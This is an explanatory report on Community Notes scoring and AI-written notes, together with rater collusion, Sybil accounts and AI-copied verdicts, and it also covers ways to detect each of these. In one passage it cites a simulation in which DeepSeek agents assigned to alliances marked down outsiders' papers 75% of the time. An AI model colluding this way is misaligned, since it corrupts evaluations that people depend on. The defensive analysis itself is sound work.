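hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all notes

A writer with 15 Helpful notes, 5 Not Helpful notes and 80 undecided ones has a hit rate of 10%. The quota rises steeply with this rate:

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 1.4% | 5 |
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

The first row shows the average for human writers, whose notes end up Helpful 10.4% of the time and Not Helpful 9.0% of the time. These rates leave out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. An AI writer therefore has to do much better than the average human writer to publish at scale.

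The quota works like a reputation score, based on a writer's hit rate over the last 14 days or the last 100 notes, whichever rate is higher. If at least eight of a writer's last ten decided notes were Not Helpful, the limit drops to two notes a day. A good record also gives a writer access to more posts. New writers can choose from about 428 posts a day, each of which has note requests from several users. The most successful writers can choose from about 24,000, many of which show much weaker signs of being misleading.

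### How the largest AI writer filters its notes

SpaceXAI's own writer, the Community Writer, uses the same public interface and has the same quota as the other writers. It first predicts which posts are likely to receive a Helpful note. Two versions of the company's Grok model then research each of those posts and draft up to three notes apiece, and ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each model.

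Further checks reject most of these drafts. One predicts whether raters will find the note helpful, and another compares it with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. A third examines screenshots of the post and the cited pages. If a note claims that a photo is out of context, for example, the same photo must appear in the source. The table follows posts from the largest feed through these stages over four weeks in June 2026:

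| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 |
| Selected as likely to get a Helpful note | 116,649 |
| With a draft note | 76,787 |
| With a note submitted to raters | 8,981 |
| With a note rated Helpful | 946 |

This resembles the last arrangement in the running example, where the automated check's flags are final and people read only what it passes. Raters can block a bad note that passes the filters, but they can't restore a good draft that the filters rejected. The first filter removed 83% of the posts in this feed, including about a quarter of those that received a Helpful note from a human writer. Miller and colleagues give no comparable figure for the rejected drafts, but submitting a small random sample of them to raters would provide one.

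Once a submitted note has at least three ratings, a deletion model checks every minute whether it is still likely to succeed, and the Community Writer withdraws it if not. This saves raters' time and protects the writer's hit rate, because a withdrawn note still counts in the total but avoids a Not Helpful verdict, which the formula would subtract.

### How AI-written notes perform

In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes while using 22% of ratings. For each displayed note, it used about a quarter as many ratings as other writers did on average. *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, an outside count based on X's public data, also shows that AI systems write a large share of Helpful notes, peaking at 58.8% on 5 May 2026.

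These figures don't show that the Community Writer's notes are better than other notes on the same posts. The Community Writer picks posts where success is likely and withdraws failing notes before they collect many ratings, and both practices reduce the number of ratings it uses. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for differences in cost or in the posts available to different AI writers.

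R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that X displayed 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human-written ones in public data from September 2025 to March 2026. Among notes that received a verdict, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were Helpful. The choice of posts could also explain some of this lead. Human writers can add a note to any post, and they write many notes about cryptocurrency scams, which AI writers largely leave alone. AI notes did better in every topic category, but posts on the same topic can still differ greatly.

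*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), first posted in April, makes a closer comparison of AI and human notes. The two MIT researchers built their own AI writer, which published 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026, and compared its notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. They discussed the work with three members of the Community Notes team, but the AI writer they tested is not SpaceXAI's.

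On these posts, the AI writer's notes had a lower display rate than people's (13.1% compared with 18.0%). But the AI writer could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes often came later and had less time to collect ratings. AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and X's algorithm keeps scores low for notes with few ratings.

Li and Bakker therefore compared the ratings themselves, on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful). Left-leaning raters and those near the political centre rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes. For right-leaning raters, the estimated difference was only about 0.01. In a separate comparison using only people who had rated every note on a post, the average helpfulness score was 0.21 for AI notes and 0.18 for human notes. The AI notes also had a slightly higher display rate, but that difference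 was not statistically significant.

On the same posts, raters found AI notes at least as helpful as human ones, but the advantage was much smaller than the platform-wide display rates suggest. The AI writer was also worse at recognising when a post needed no correction, and it sometimes mistook jokes or opinions for factual claims. When raters found fault with a note, they called it unnecessary in an average of 36.6% of ratings for AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes.

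All these studies measure raters' approval rather than accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but those notes came from before X admitted AI writers. The distinction matters more now because the Community Writer's models learned from past ratings which notes people like. If raters tend to overlook a certain kind of error, the models could miss it too.

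X also introduced collaborative notes in February 2026. Grok drafts each note and revises it in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analysed 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. Feedback made the notes more helpful, especially when it challenged the draft's main claim. Even so, X displayed collaborative notes less often than notes written by people or AI alone, probably partly because of a shortage of raters. Collaborative notes also mostly covered posts that had attracted no other notes, so their low display rate doesn't show that human feedback is unhelpful.

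### How ratings decide which notes appear

The main scoring algorithm counts a rating of Helpful as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. It predicts each rating as follows:

rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

- **The global mean** is the general level of ratings across the system.
- **The rater intercept** is how generous a rater is. It is similar to severity in the Rasch model, with the sign reversed.
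- **The note intercept** is how helpful people find a note after accounting for the other terms. This is the note's helpfulness score.
- **The factors** place raters and notes on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from who tends to agree with whom. In practice, it largely matches the political left and right. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product is positive and the predicted rating rises.

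The algorithm chooses the values that best predict the ratings, subject to a penalty on large values. According to Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, the penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors. So when shared viewpoint could explain a note's support, the algorithm attributes most of that support to the factors rather than the note intercept.

Suppose 20 people rate a note. Without the note's own terms, the algorithm would predict a rating of 0.4 from each of them. Their factors are either +0.8 or −0.8, depending on their side. With Laprevotte's figures for the penalties, and everything about the raters held fixed, the note intercept depends on who supports the note:

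| Ratings | Note intercept |
|---|---|
| 20 Helpful, all from one side | 0.13 |
| 10 Helpful from one side, 10 Not Helpful from the other | 0.07 |
| 10 Helpful from each side | 0.41 |

To become Helpful, a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40, a factor between −0.5 and +0.5, and a pass on several smaller checks. Only the last note in the table reaches 0.40. The first received the same ratings but falls short because they all came from people who usually agree with one another. This scoring makes it hard for one political side to get a note displayed by outnumbering the other.

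The 0.40 threshold also requires a minimum amount of evidence, because the penalty has the same effect as adding about nine ratings with no support. When support is balanced between the two sides, the intercept is:

note intercept = total support beyond what the raters' generosity predicts / (number of ratings + 9)

In the last row of the table, each Helpful rating is 0.6 above the predicted 0.4, so the intercept is 20 × 0.6 / 29 = 0.41. If similar raters all rated a note Helpful, ten ratings would give an intercept of 0.32, and it would take 18 to reach 0.40.

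Laprevotte points out that, under this formula, a Helpful rating can count against a note. If the nineteenth rater is so generous that the algorithm already predicts a rating of 0.9, their Helpful rating adds only 0.1 to the total support. The intercept then falls from 0.40 to 0.39, and the note misses the threshold.

Many notes fail only because too few people rate them. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that had passed every other main check. About a third had too few ratings but enough average support to reach 0.40 if further ratings were similar. Since late 2025, X has also used a second scoring model that can display notes with fewer ratings. Laprevotte proposes displaying a note when its evidence is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for several notes that X has already displayed. In a test on past data, this would have displayed 35,945 more notes, and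 notes that both methods chose would have appeared a median of 0.9 hours earlier.

The Community Notes algorithm measures whether people who usually disagree both find a note helpful, not whether the note is true, so more ratings wouldn't help an accurate note that is unwelcome to one side. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) studied 1.9 million notes and argue that requiring cross-party support leaves too much polarising content without a note.

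### The rater score

Community Notes also scores its raters and can exclude those with poor records. The rules described here come from an older version of its guide, *Contributor helpfulness scores*. X has since changed its scoring, and the current rules are in the official guide.

In that version, the algorithm scored notes twice. It used the first round to calculate each rater's score, then left out low-scoring raters in the second. The formula was:

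rater score = (s − 10h) / t

Here t is the number of valid ratings a person has made, s is how many of them matched the note's final status, and h is the number of extremely abusive notes the person rated as helpful, each of which deducts ten points. Raters needed a score of at least 0.66 and at least ten ratings in total for their ratings to count in the second round.

A rating was valid only if the person made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note received its first verdict. Otherwise, people could have raised their scores by copying the verdicts on old notes. If a verdict was later reversed, ratings made before the reversal counted as valid.

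A rater with 30 matches in 40 valid ratings scores 30/40 = 0.75. If that person endorses one abusive note, the score falls to (30 − 10)/40 = 0.50, and the second round leaves out their ratings. They would need 19 correct matches in a row to get back to 0.66, or about 72 more valid ratings at their usual success rate. A rater with 300 matches in 400 would fall only to 0.725, and their ratings would still count in the second round. The penalty is much harsher on people with short records.

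The cut-off is also unreliable for newcomers because the formula has no prior to stabilize scores based on few ratings. After ten valid ratings, a rater who matches the final verdict 75% of the time in the long run would have about a 22% chance of scoring below 0.66.

The time limit prevents raters from copying a verdict, but they can still guess what it will be. Most notes never receive a verdict, and rating those notes earns nothing. A rater who wants a high score therefore has reason to avoid divisive notes and to rate the rest as they expect the group to.

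### Do raters conform to the expected verdict?

In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such conformity after the programme introduced Rating Impact, another consensus-based score, in September 2022. A person's score rises when their rating matches a note's final status and falls when it doesn't. New contributors need a score of 5 before they can write notes, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025).

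Conformity would be particularly harmful in this system because the algorithm treats agreement between raters who usually disagree as evidence of quality. In the earlier table, a note that ten raters on one side supported and ten on the other opposed had an intercept of 0.07. If all ten opponents expected the note to succeed and rated it Helpful to protect their scores, its intercept would rise to 0.41. The algorithm could not distinguish it from a note that both sides really found helpful.

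Alimohammadi and colleagues used the public ratings to estimate raters' viewpoints before and after 1 October 2022. Several measures changed:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters on the minority side | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Correlation between viewpoint alignment and ratings, for 1,202 people active in both periods | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Posts on controversial topics whose first note became Helpful | 6.1% | 12.6% |
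| Posts on other topics whose first note became Helpful | 6.2% | 19.9% |
| Average squared error when predicting the next week's ratings | 0.093 | 0.163 |

The second row means that people's ratings depended less on whether a note matched their viewpoint. Among raters on the minority side, the share of ratings given to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. Conformity would produce both changes.

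But much else changed at about the same time. The programme relaxed its definition of a Helpful note, which may have helped uncontroversial notes most. In November 2022, it became Community Notes and began showing highly rated notes directly under posts. The United States held midterm elections that month, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company. Any of these events could have changed who took part and which notes they saw. Alimohammadi and colleagues say their topic comparisons are descriptive and don't identify the cause.

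New raters could have reduced the minority's share even if nobody changed their behaviour. To check this, the researchers compared people who joined before October with those who joined in the next three months. The earlier group's estimated viewpoints shifted further towards the majority, which makes it less likely that newcomers explain the whole decline. The comparison is weakened because the algorithm pulls estimates for people with few ratings towards zero, so newcomers' estimates may change simply because they rate more notes.

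The fall in correlation doesn't have this problem, since it comes from the same 1,202 people. But the score may have improved the ratings by encouraging people to judge notes on their quality instead of their politics, which would weaken the link between viewpoint and ratings just as conformity would. Notes also became somewhat less partisan on average, leaving raters less to disagree about.

Conformity alone can't easily explain the rise in prediction error. If raters all moved towards the same expected verdict, their ratings of a note would become more alike, and the note intercept would capture much of the change. Ratings should then have become easier to predict, unless raters' guesses about the verdict varied widely. An influx of new raters or unfamiliar topics seems a more plausible explanation.

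Contributors have an incentive to conform, but these data don't establish that it caused the changes. X could test this by hiding the score from a random half of new contributors, letting that half write notes regardless of their score, and comparing how the two groups rate the same notes. Researchers who can't run that experiment could check whether people rate differently just before and just after they earn the right to write notes.

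### Weighting raters by the stability of their residuals

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose a way to weight raters that doesn't depend on whether they match the final verdict:

1. Fit the usual model to all the ratings.
2. For each rating, calculate the residual, which is the actual rating minus the predicted one. The prediction already accounts for the person's generosity and viewpoint.
3. For each rater, calculate the average squared residual, σ².
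4. Fit the model again, giving each rater a weight of 1/σ².

Suppose one rater's ratings typically differ from the predictions by 0.2 and another's by 0.4. Their average squared residuals are 0.04 and 0.16, so their weights are 25 and 6.25. The first rater has four times as much influence, even if they belong to the political minority and often disagree with the final verdict. Under the s/t rater score, the same person could fall below 0.66 and have no influence in the second round.

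The researchers tested this method on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024. When it predicted the following week's ratings, its median absolute error was 28.0% lower than the usual model's, but its mean absolute error was only 5.7% lower. The method therefore improved typical predictions much more than it reduced large errors.

Stable residuals don't necessarily mean good judgment. Someone who rates every note Helpful has a high rater intercept, and their residuals vary only because notes differ in helpfulness and viewpoint. If their ratings typically differ from the predictions by 0.2, they get a weight of 25, while a careful rater whose ratings typically differ by 0.35 gets a weight of about 8. The method would then give about three times as much influence to the first rater, who may not be reading the notes.

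It may also reduce the influence of raters who sometimes cross party lines. A strict partisan's ratings are easy to predict, while someone who usually sides with one party but makes exceptions for good notes from the other has larger residuals. The algorithm relies on those exceptions to identify notes with support from both sides.

Experts could lose influence for a similar reason. The model adjusts for disagreements along a single scale of viewpoints. If a doctor spots medical errors that both political sides miss, that scale can't explain the doctor's ratings, so the model would treat them as random error even though they are correct. The method therefore protects a consistent political minority better than a minority with specialist knowledge.

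Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their weights give the most precise estimates of helpfulness among methods of this kind. One assumption is that everyone rates honestly, so the proof doesn't show that the new weights would stop people from conforming, a question the researchers leave open. Better predictions of ratings also don't guarantee better decisions about notes. Before adopting the method, a platform could compare both sets of weights on notes that professional fact-checkers have independently judged, including some that were accurate but unpopular.

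## Collusion and fake accounts

Raters collude when they coordinate their verdicts instead of judging independently. Raters who happen to make the same mistakes look more reliable than they are. Colluders create this effect on purpose and can choose which outputs to get wrong.

Suppose five reviewers judge every output, the majority decides, and each reviewer is right 90% of the time. Three of them then agree to pass all the defective outputs from one supplier, which make up 5% of the work, and judge everything else honestly. The three always win the vote on those outputs, which raises their consensus-based scores and lowers the honest reviewers' scores:

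| Reviewer | Score before | Score after | True accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each colluder | 90% | 91% | 85.5% |
| Each honest reviewer | 90% | 86% | 90% |

If the organisation uses these scores as weights, the colluders also gain influence over the rest of the work.

### Promotion, suppression and Sybil accounts

In mutual promotion, members of a group approve one another's work. This requires raters who have a stake in the outputs, such as Community Notes contributors who both write and rate notes. In targeted suppression, a group rejects good work that it wants to keep out. One party can do either by running Sybil accounts, which are multiple accounts made to look like independent raters.

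Colluders can also be separate people who coordinate in public. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a particular note as not helpful. The note had earned Helpful status within about three hours and lost it after about a day. Researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal worked, because notes also lose their status through ordinary ratings.

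Promotion and suppression do different kinds of damage. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, simulated 6,660 academic conferences at which authors reviewed one another's papers. Four reviewers scored each paper, and each conference accepted the top 27%. For every 1% of reviews that were dishonest, promotion changed 4.4% of the list of accepted papers and suppression changed 0.7%. But suppression lowered the correlation between scores and quality by 0.20, while promotion hardly affected it.

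Collusion and marking down rivals also reinforce each other. A lone reviewer who pushes a rival's paper below the cut-off frees one place, but their own paper is unlikely to fill it. A ring of five reviewers has about five times as many papers that could fill that place, with the same risk of an audit.

Li and colleagues also ran 90 conferences with language models as the researchers. DeepSeek agents told that they belonged to an alliance marked down outsiders' papers in 75% of opportunities, compared with 12% for agents outside the alliances. When members were told to count only their own papers as successes, they still marked down outsiders' papers 39% of the time. An organisation whose AI agents rate one another should probably not tell them which outputs come from their own team.

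### A coordinated minority on Community Notes

Nobody knows which real Community Notes raters are dishonest, so *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests the published algorithm on simulated raters. Each dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, with the same mix of ratings as on X. The researchers set each note's true helpfulness, so they could count the algorithm's mistakes. They then had some of the simulated raters mark down every helpful note that leaned towards one side.

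When these raters made up about 20% of the total, the algorithm displayed none of the helpful notes they targeted. The share of all targeted notes that appeared fell from about 20% to 1%, while notes on the other side were unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, a smaller group could suppress the targeted notes. Across the conditions tested, suppressing 90% of the targeted helpful notes took between 5% and 19% of raters.

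The algorithm's main protection was the rater score, which it used to exclude people whose ratings matched too few final verdicts. In a version where dishonest raters marked down helpful notes on both sides, this protection worked well until they made up about 12% of raters. By then they had changed so many verdicts that their scores stayed above the cut-off.

These percentages don't translate directly to X. Five per cent of the 1.15 million raters in the public data would be about 58,000 people. But the simulated colluders rated notes at random, whereas real contributors choose what to rate, so a much smaller group could supply a large share of the ratings on a few notes. According to *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026), a small minority of contributors also provides a disproportionate share of all ratings, and this minority is much more politically polarised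 than contributors overall.

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, a study by Stanford researchers and the system's operators, found that coordinated accounts could sometimes create a false appearance of agreement between the two sides. X's safeguards against this include:

- **Correlated-rater detection.** X looks for accounts with unusual patterns of rating together. It can drop their ratings or recalculate a note's score without them.
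- **Population sampling.** X recalculates the score using only ratings that it asked contributors for. If the result differs too much from the score based on all ratings, the note can't become Helpful.
- **An activity check.** X recalculates the score without the most active 0.1% of raters. A note that then scores too low has to collect more ratings.
- **Minimum support.** A note needs at least four Helpful ratings from each side.

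Each safeguard can delay or block a good note. The last three can only hold notes back, so they protect against false promotion but not against the suppression that Truong and colleagues simulated. An unexplained drop in the share of notes displayed from one side would be a useful warning sign of suppression. X would need an independent way to tell which side a note is on, because manipulation makes the algorithm's own estimates less accurate.

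### Pooled ratings of AI agents

Cairn is a service in which AI agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they have used. It uses a beta reputation score in which a rating loses half its weight every three days. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) tested the scoring in simulations where agents called on one another for tasks and then rated the results. Some agents were slanderers, which gave every peer the lowest rating. The system wrongly flagged almost no honest agents while slanderers were a clear minority of raters, but it flagged nearly all honest agents as the slanderers' share approached half.

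The failure is sudden because an agent is flagged only when its average score falls below a cut-off. A reliable agent gets a 1 from honest raters and a 0 from slanderers, so its average is roughly the share of honest raters. With a cut-off of 0.5, the agent is safe when 60% of raters are honest and flagged when 40% are. The scores fall gradually, so an organisation that tracks average scores would get an earlier warning than one that only counts flagged agents.

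Cairn also limits the effect of a single rating by pulling scores based on little evidence towards 0.5. This does little against a group. With Cairn's formula, several worst-possible ratings in quick succession would have these effects on a new agent:

| Worst ratings received | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.18 |

A limit per account works only if each account belongs to a different person. ERC-8004, a public standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains, doesn't require this. Its only restriction is that an agent's owner or operator can't rate the agent from their own account. Xiong, Li and colleagues examined every rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026). They traced the source of the first funds in each reviewer's account and treated accounts that shared a source as suspected Sybils.

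| Blockchain | Rated agents | Reviewers suspected | Ratings from suspects | Agents with no ratings after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 1,559 | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 4,310 | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Base | 28,592 | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% |

A currency exchange or a platform might fund accounts for many unrelated users, so a shared source of funds isn't proof. However, the largest groups also moved from agent to agent, reusing the same scores and labels. Genuine reviews would be hard to recognise in any case, because at least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task.

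Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a verifiable transaction and capping the influence of each source of funds. People who tried an agent for free might then be unable to rate it, and the cap would also affect honest users who share a funder. Proof of payment makes fake ratings more expensive but doesn't rule them out, because an owner could still pay their own agent from another account.

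### Random assignment

Colluders can decide an output's fate only if they get to review it. In Li and colleagues' simulation, the chance of this depended mainly on whether reviewers could influence their assignments. Many conferences let reviewers bid for the papers they want to review. The table shows the share of a ring's papers that got in because of collusion, among 10,000 reviewers:

| Assignment | Ring of 5 | Ring of 20 |
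|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.055% | 0.243% |
| 10% of allies' bids granted | 11.2% | 42.7% |
| 30% of allies' bids granted | 29.2% | 71.0% |

Under random assignment, the expected number of allies among a paper's reviewers is:

E = reviewers per paper × allies / other people in the pool

For the ring of 20, an ally reviews about 0.76% of the ring's papers (4 × 19 / 9,999). A dishonest top score changes the decision for only about 31% of those, so collusion changes the decision for roughly 0.24% of the ring's papers. Doubling the pool would halve this figure.

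When reviewers can bid on papers, a large reviewer pool no longer protects against collusion. If 19 allies bid on a paper and each has a 30% chance of getting it, the chance that none of them does is 0.7¹⁹, or about 0.1%, however many other reviewers there are. The resulting 71.0% is close to the maximum, since about 27% of papers would get in anyway. To keep the chance of an allied reviewer below 10%, the conference could grant no more than 0.55% of the allies' bids.

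The formula for E applies to output review because it depends only on who is likely to be on a panel, but the 71.0% figure doesn't, since it depends on the conference's quota, its four reviewers per paper and its averaging of scores. Li and colleagues matched the honest conferences to real acceptance rates and to how often two committees disagree, but they assumed how the rings behave. Most output review has no quota, so blocking one chatbot reply doesn't free a place for another. Reviewers therefore have less reason to suppress good work unless the outputs compete, as on a leaderboard.

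An organisation can calculate its own exposure. If five reviewers collude and the work is assigned at random, these are the chances that they control the verdict on a given output:

| Size of pool | One reviewer decides | Majority of three decides |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.006% |

If reviewers pick outputs from a shared queue instead, the five could control nearly any output they wanted.

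Random assignment has the drawback of not directing outputs to the people best able to judge them. Drawing only from specialists brings back some of the risk of collusion. If only six reviewers can judge replies about a rare drug and two of them collude, those two will form a majority on 20% of panels of three.

### Finding groups that rate together

A co-rating test looks for pairs of raters who agree more often than independent raters would. Two independent reviewers with the error rates in the running example agree on about 75% of flagged outputs. Suppose an organisation has 200 reviewers, and every pair has reviewed 100 of the same flagged outputs. Five reviewers collude and always give the same verdict. Another ten are honest doctors who trained together and agree on 90% of outputs.

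| Pairs of reviewers | Number of pairs | Flagged at 85 or more agreements | Flagged at 91 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both colluders | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Both doctors from the same programme | 45 | about 43 | about 20 |
| All others | 19,845 | about 220 | about 1 |

An ordinary pair has a 1.1% chance of reaching the threshold of 85 by luck, which produces about 220 false alarms among nearly 20,000 pairs. Raising the threshold to 91 removes almost all of those, but it still flags twice as many pairs of honest doctors as pairs of colluders. No threshold can fix this, because the doctors really do judge alike.

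The stricter threshold also misses careful colluders. A pair that coordinates on 20 of the 100 outputs and judges the rest independently will agree on about 80, well below 91.

Researchers studying conference reviewing have run into the same problems. In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) planted artificial rings in two sets of bids and tested several fraud-detection methods on them. Many groups of honest reviewers had bid on one another's papers as heavily as some rings. Even when ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, the best method's list of suspects overlapped with the ring by only 31% on average. A list of ten names with five of the colluders would score about 33%. Jecmen and colleagues warn that false accusations could damage honest people's reputations.

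A better test is whether a group changes the results in its own favour. In *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026) remove a suspected group's reviews and recalculate which papers are accepted. One test measures how many of the group's own papers are no longer accepted, and another how much the average scores of other people's papers rise. They then repeat the calculation for random groups of the same size. If four of 999 random groups have at least as much influence as the suspected group, the p-value is (1 + 4)/(1 + 999) = 0.5%, and the group counts as suspicious at a limit of 1%.

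The limit controls false alarms only for groups that resemble random ones. Honest colleagues who share a taste for certain work might also favour each other's papers, so they could exceed the limit without coordinating. The method also requires an honest majority, and its evaluation used artificial collusion because confirmed cases aren't available. *CABAL* (2026) handles like-minded groups better, within a simulation, by ranking the same reviewers in an honest version and a collusive one. A detector that already ranks them as suspicious in the honest version is responding to something other than collusion.

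Detection can also start from the outputs. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, measure how far each item's ratings depart from their usual distribution, without looking at who gave them. They subtract the departure expected by chance, then add up the results for every item an account has rated. An account that repeatedly rates items with distorted ratings gets a high suspicion score, even if it never rates alongside the same accounts twice.

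In tests with artificial manipulation added to Amazon reviews, this score worked no better than chance when each account took part only once, so it does not detect throwaway accounts. When the same accounts returned repeatedly, a manipulating account outscored an ordinary one up to 79.7% of the time. In a test that mixed two kinds of coordination, this figure was 75.0% for the better single method and 87.4% when the score was combined with a co-rating measure. Honest people who often rate controversial items could also score highly, so a high score justifies investigation but does not prove manipulation.

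Even reliable detection may not deter collusion. In one of Li and colleagues' simulations, reviewers chose their own allies in a pool of 100. Collusion lowered the total quality of accepted papers by 40% without detection and by 35% with detection, even though about 324 pairs were flagged per run.

### Identity checks, delayed disclosure and limits on influence

Identity checks make Sybil accounts more expensive. X requires a phone number from a trusted carrier before anyone can rate notes. Selvam and colleagues point out that stricter checks would also exclude legitimate contributors. Identity checks help most on open platforms, since an employer already knows who its reviewers are. They wouldn't stop the Telegram subscribers if those were real people with one account each.

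Hiding verdicts until the decision is final makes coordination harder, because colluders can't see how many more votes they need or confirm that a partner kept a promise. X publishes its ratings data with a 48-hour delay, so nobody can use it to follow a note's score in real time. The delay also means outsiders can't check a decision while most people are seeing the post. Complete secrecy would be worse, since independent researchers needed the published code and data to find the weaknesses described above.

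Limiting each rater's influence reduces what one dishonest rater can do. One such limit is the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores before averaging. Suppose three honest reviewers give a paper 3, 5 and 5 out of 10 and an ally gives it 10. The ordinary average is 5.75 and the trimmed mean is 5. If a second ally also gives a 10, replacing one of the reviewers who gave a 5, the average is 7 but the trimmed mean is 7.5, so trimming now helps the colluders. In Li and colleagues' simulation, trimming removed 31% of a colluding ring's advantage in pools of 50.

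Trimming also discards honest outliers. If only one reviewer notices a dangerous dose and gives the advice a low score, trimming removes that score first. An organisation checking medical advice could use a trimmed mean for quality ratings but review the advice again if any reviewer flags a safety problem.

### Known-answer items for suspected colluders

Ordinary known-answer items won't expose colluders who are dishonest about only one supplier. The three colluders in the opening example are right on 90% of everything else, so they would pass the same test as their honest colleagues. Random audits also catch such reviewers slowly. In Li and colleagues' simulation, each dishonest review had a 1% chance of being audited, so a reviewer who wrote 20 of them had an 82% chance of avoiding an audit.

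Known-answer items that resemble the colluders' targets are much more effective. An honest reviewer with a sensitivity of 80% has a 0.03% chance of missing five defects in a row, if the errors are independent. A reviewer who passes five known defects from one supplier but catches those from others is therefore suspect. The defects should be of different kinds, because the doctors who trained together might all miss a kind that their programme never covered.

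It is hard to know which reviewers to test on which suppliers. With 200 reviewers and 50 suppliers, using five test items for every pair would take 50,000 verdicts. At the threshold of 91, the co-rating test would flag about 17 reviewers, and testing each of them with five items from one suspicious supplier would take about 85 verdicts.

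## Raters who lean on AI or defer to it

Reviewers who rely on the same AI model can give matching verdicts without contacting one another. Some paste in a model's answer instead of judging for themselves. Others accept the automated check's verdict, which they saw before reading the output. In both cases, the review the organisation pays for may add no independent judgment.

### What copying costs

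In the running example, an independent reviewer who reads everything the check passed catches 40 of the 50 defects it missed. A reviewer who copies the check's verdict half the time catches only 20, because every copied verdict on a missed defect is a pass.

The reviewer's measured accuracy moves the other way. The check is more accurate than the reviewer, so copying it improves the reviewer's error rates on a random sample of all outputs:

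| Share of verdicts copied | Sensitivity | Specificity | Check's 50 misses caught | Check's 475 false alarms cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 90% | 40 | about 427 |
| Half | 85% | 92.5% | 20 | about 214 |
| All | 90% | 95% | 0 | 0 |

The reviewer who always copies the check would rank highest on a reputation score based on randomly chosen known-answer items. Agreement with the check would also rise as reviewers copied more, from 85% to 93% to 100%, and a manager could easily take that as a sign that the check works well.

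### How common AI use is among paid raters

In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that multiple contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One contractor's impression was that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which recruits people for AI training. Mercor said that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

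According to an internal document that Cox obtained, the people who check other contractors' work are not allowed to use AI-detection tools, because these are unreliable. They look instead for signs such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. They are also barred from telling a contractor why they suspect AI use, since that would make it easier to hide. But without knowing the reason, an honest contractor who works fast has very little to appeal against.

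Most of these signs appear only in written answers. A pass-or-flag verdict copied from a chatbot looks like any other verdict, and only its timing might reveal the copying.

The available measurements also concern written answers. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen answers they believed came from a language model. Among those with more than five years' experience, the figure was 60%. These are shares of researchers, so they don't show how many workers used AI. The paper cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform for paid studies, said they had used language models to answer open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of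 the survey itself.

Raters could use AI more or less often than people doing writing tasks. They have less to gain from a chatbot because clicking a verdict takes less effort than writing a paragraph, but they are also less likely to get caught.

### Peer prediction step by step

Peer prediction offers a way to look for copied verdicts without knowing the right answers. It scores raters by whether their verdicts carry information about other raters' verdicts beyond what chance would produce. For pass-or-flag verdicts, a version called correlated agreement works like this:

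1. Pick an output that the rater judged and a random peer who also judged it. The rater gains a point if the two verdicts match.
2. Pick a different output that the peer judged. The rater loses a point if their verdict on the first output matches the peer's verdict on this one.
3. Repeat this for many outputs and average the results.

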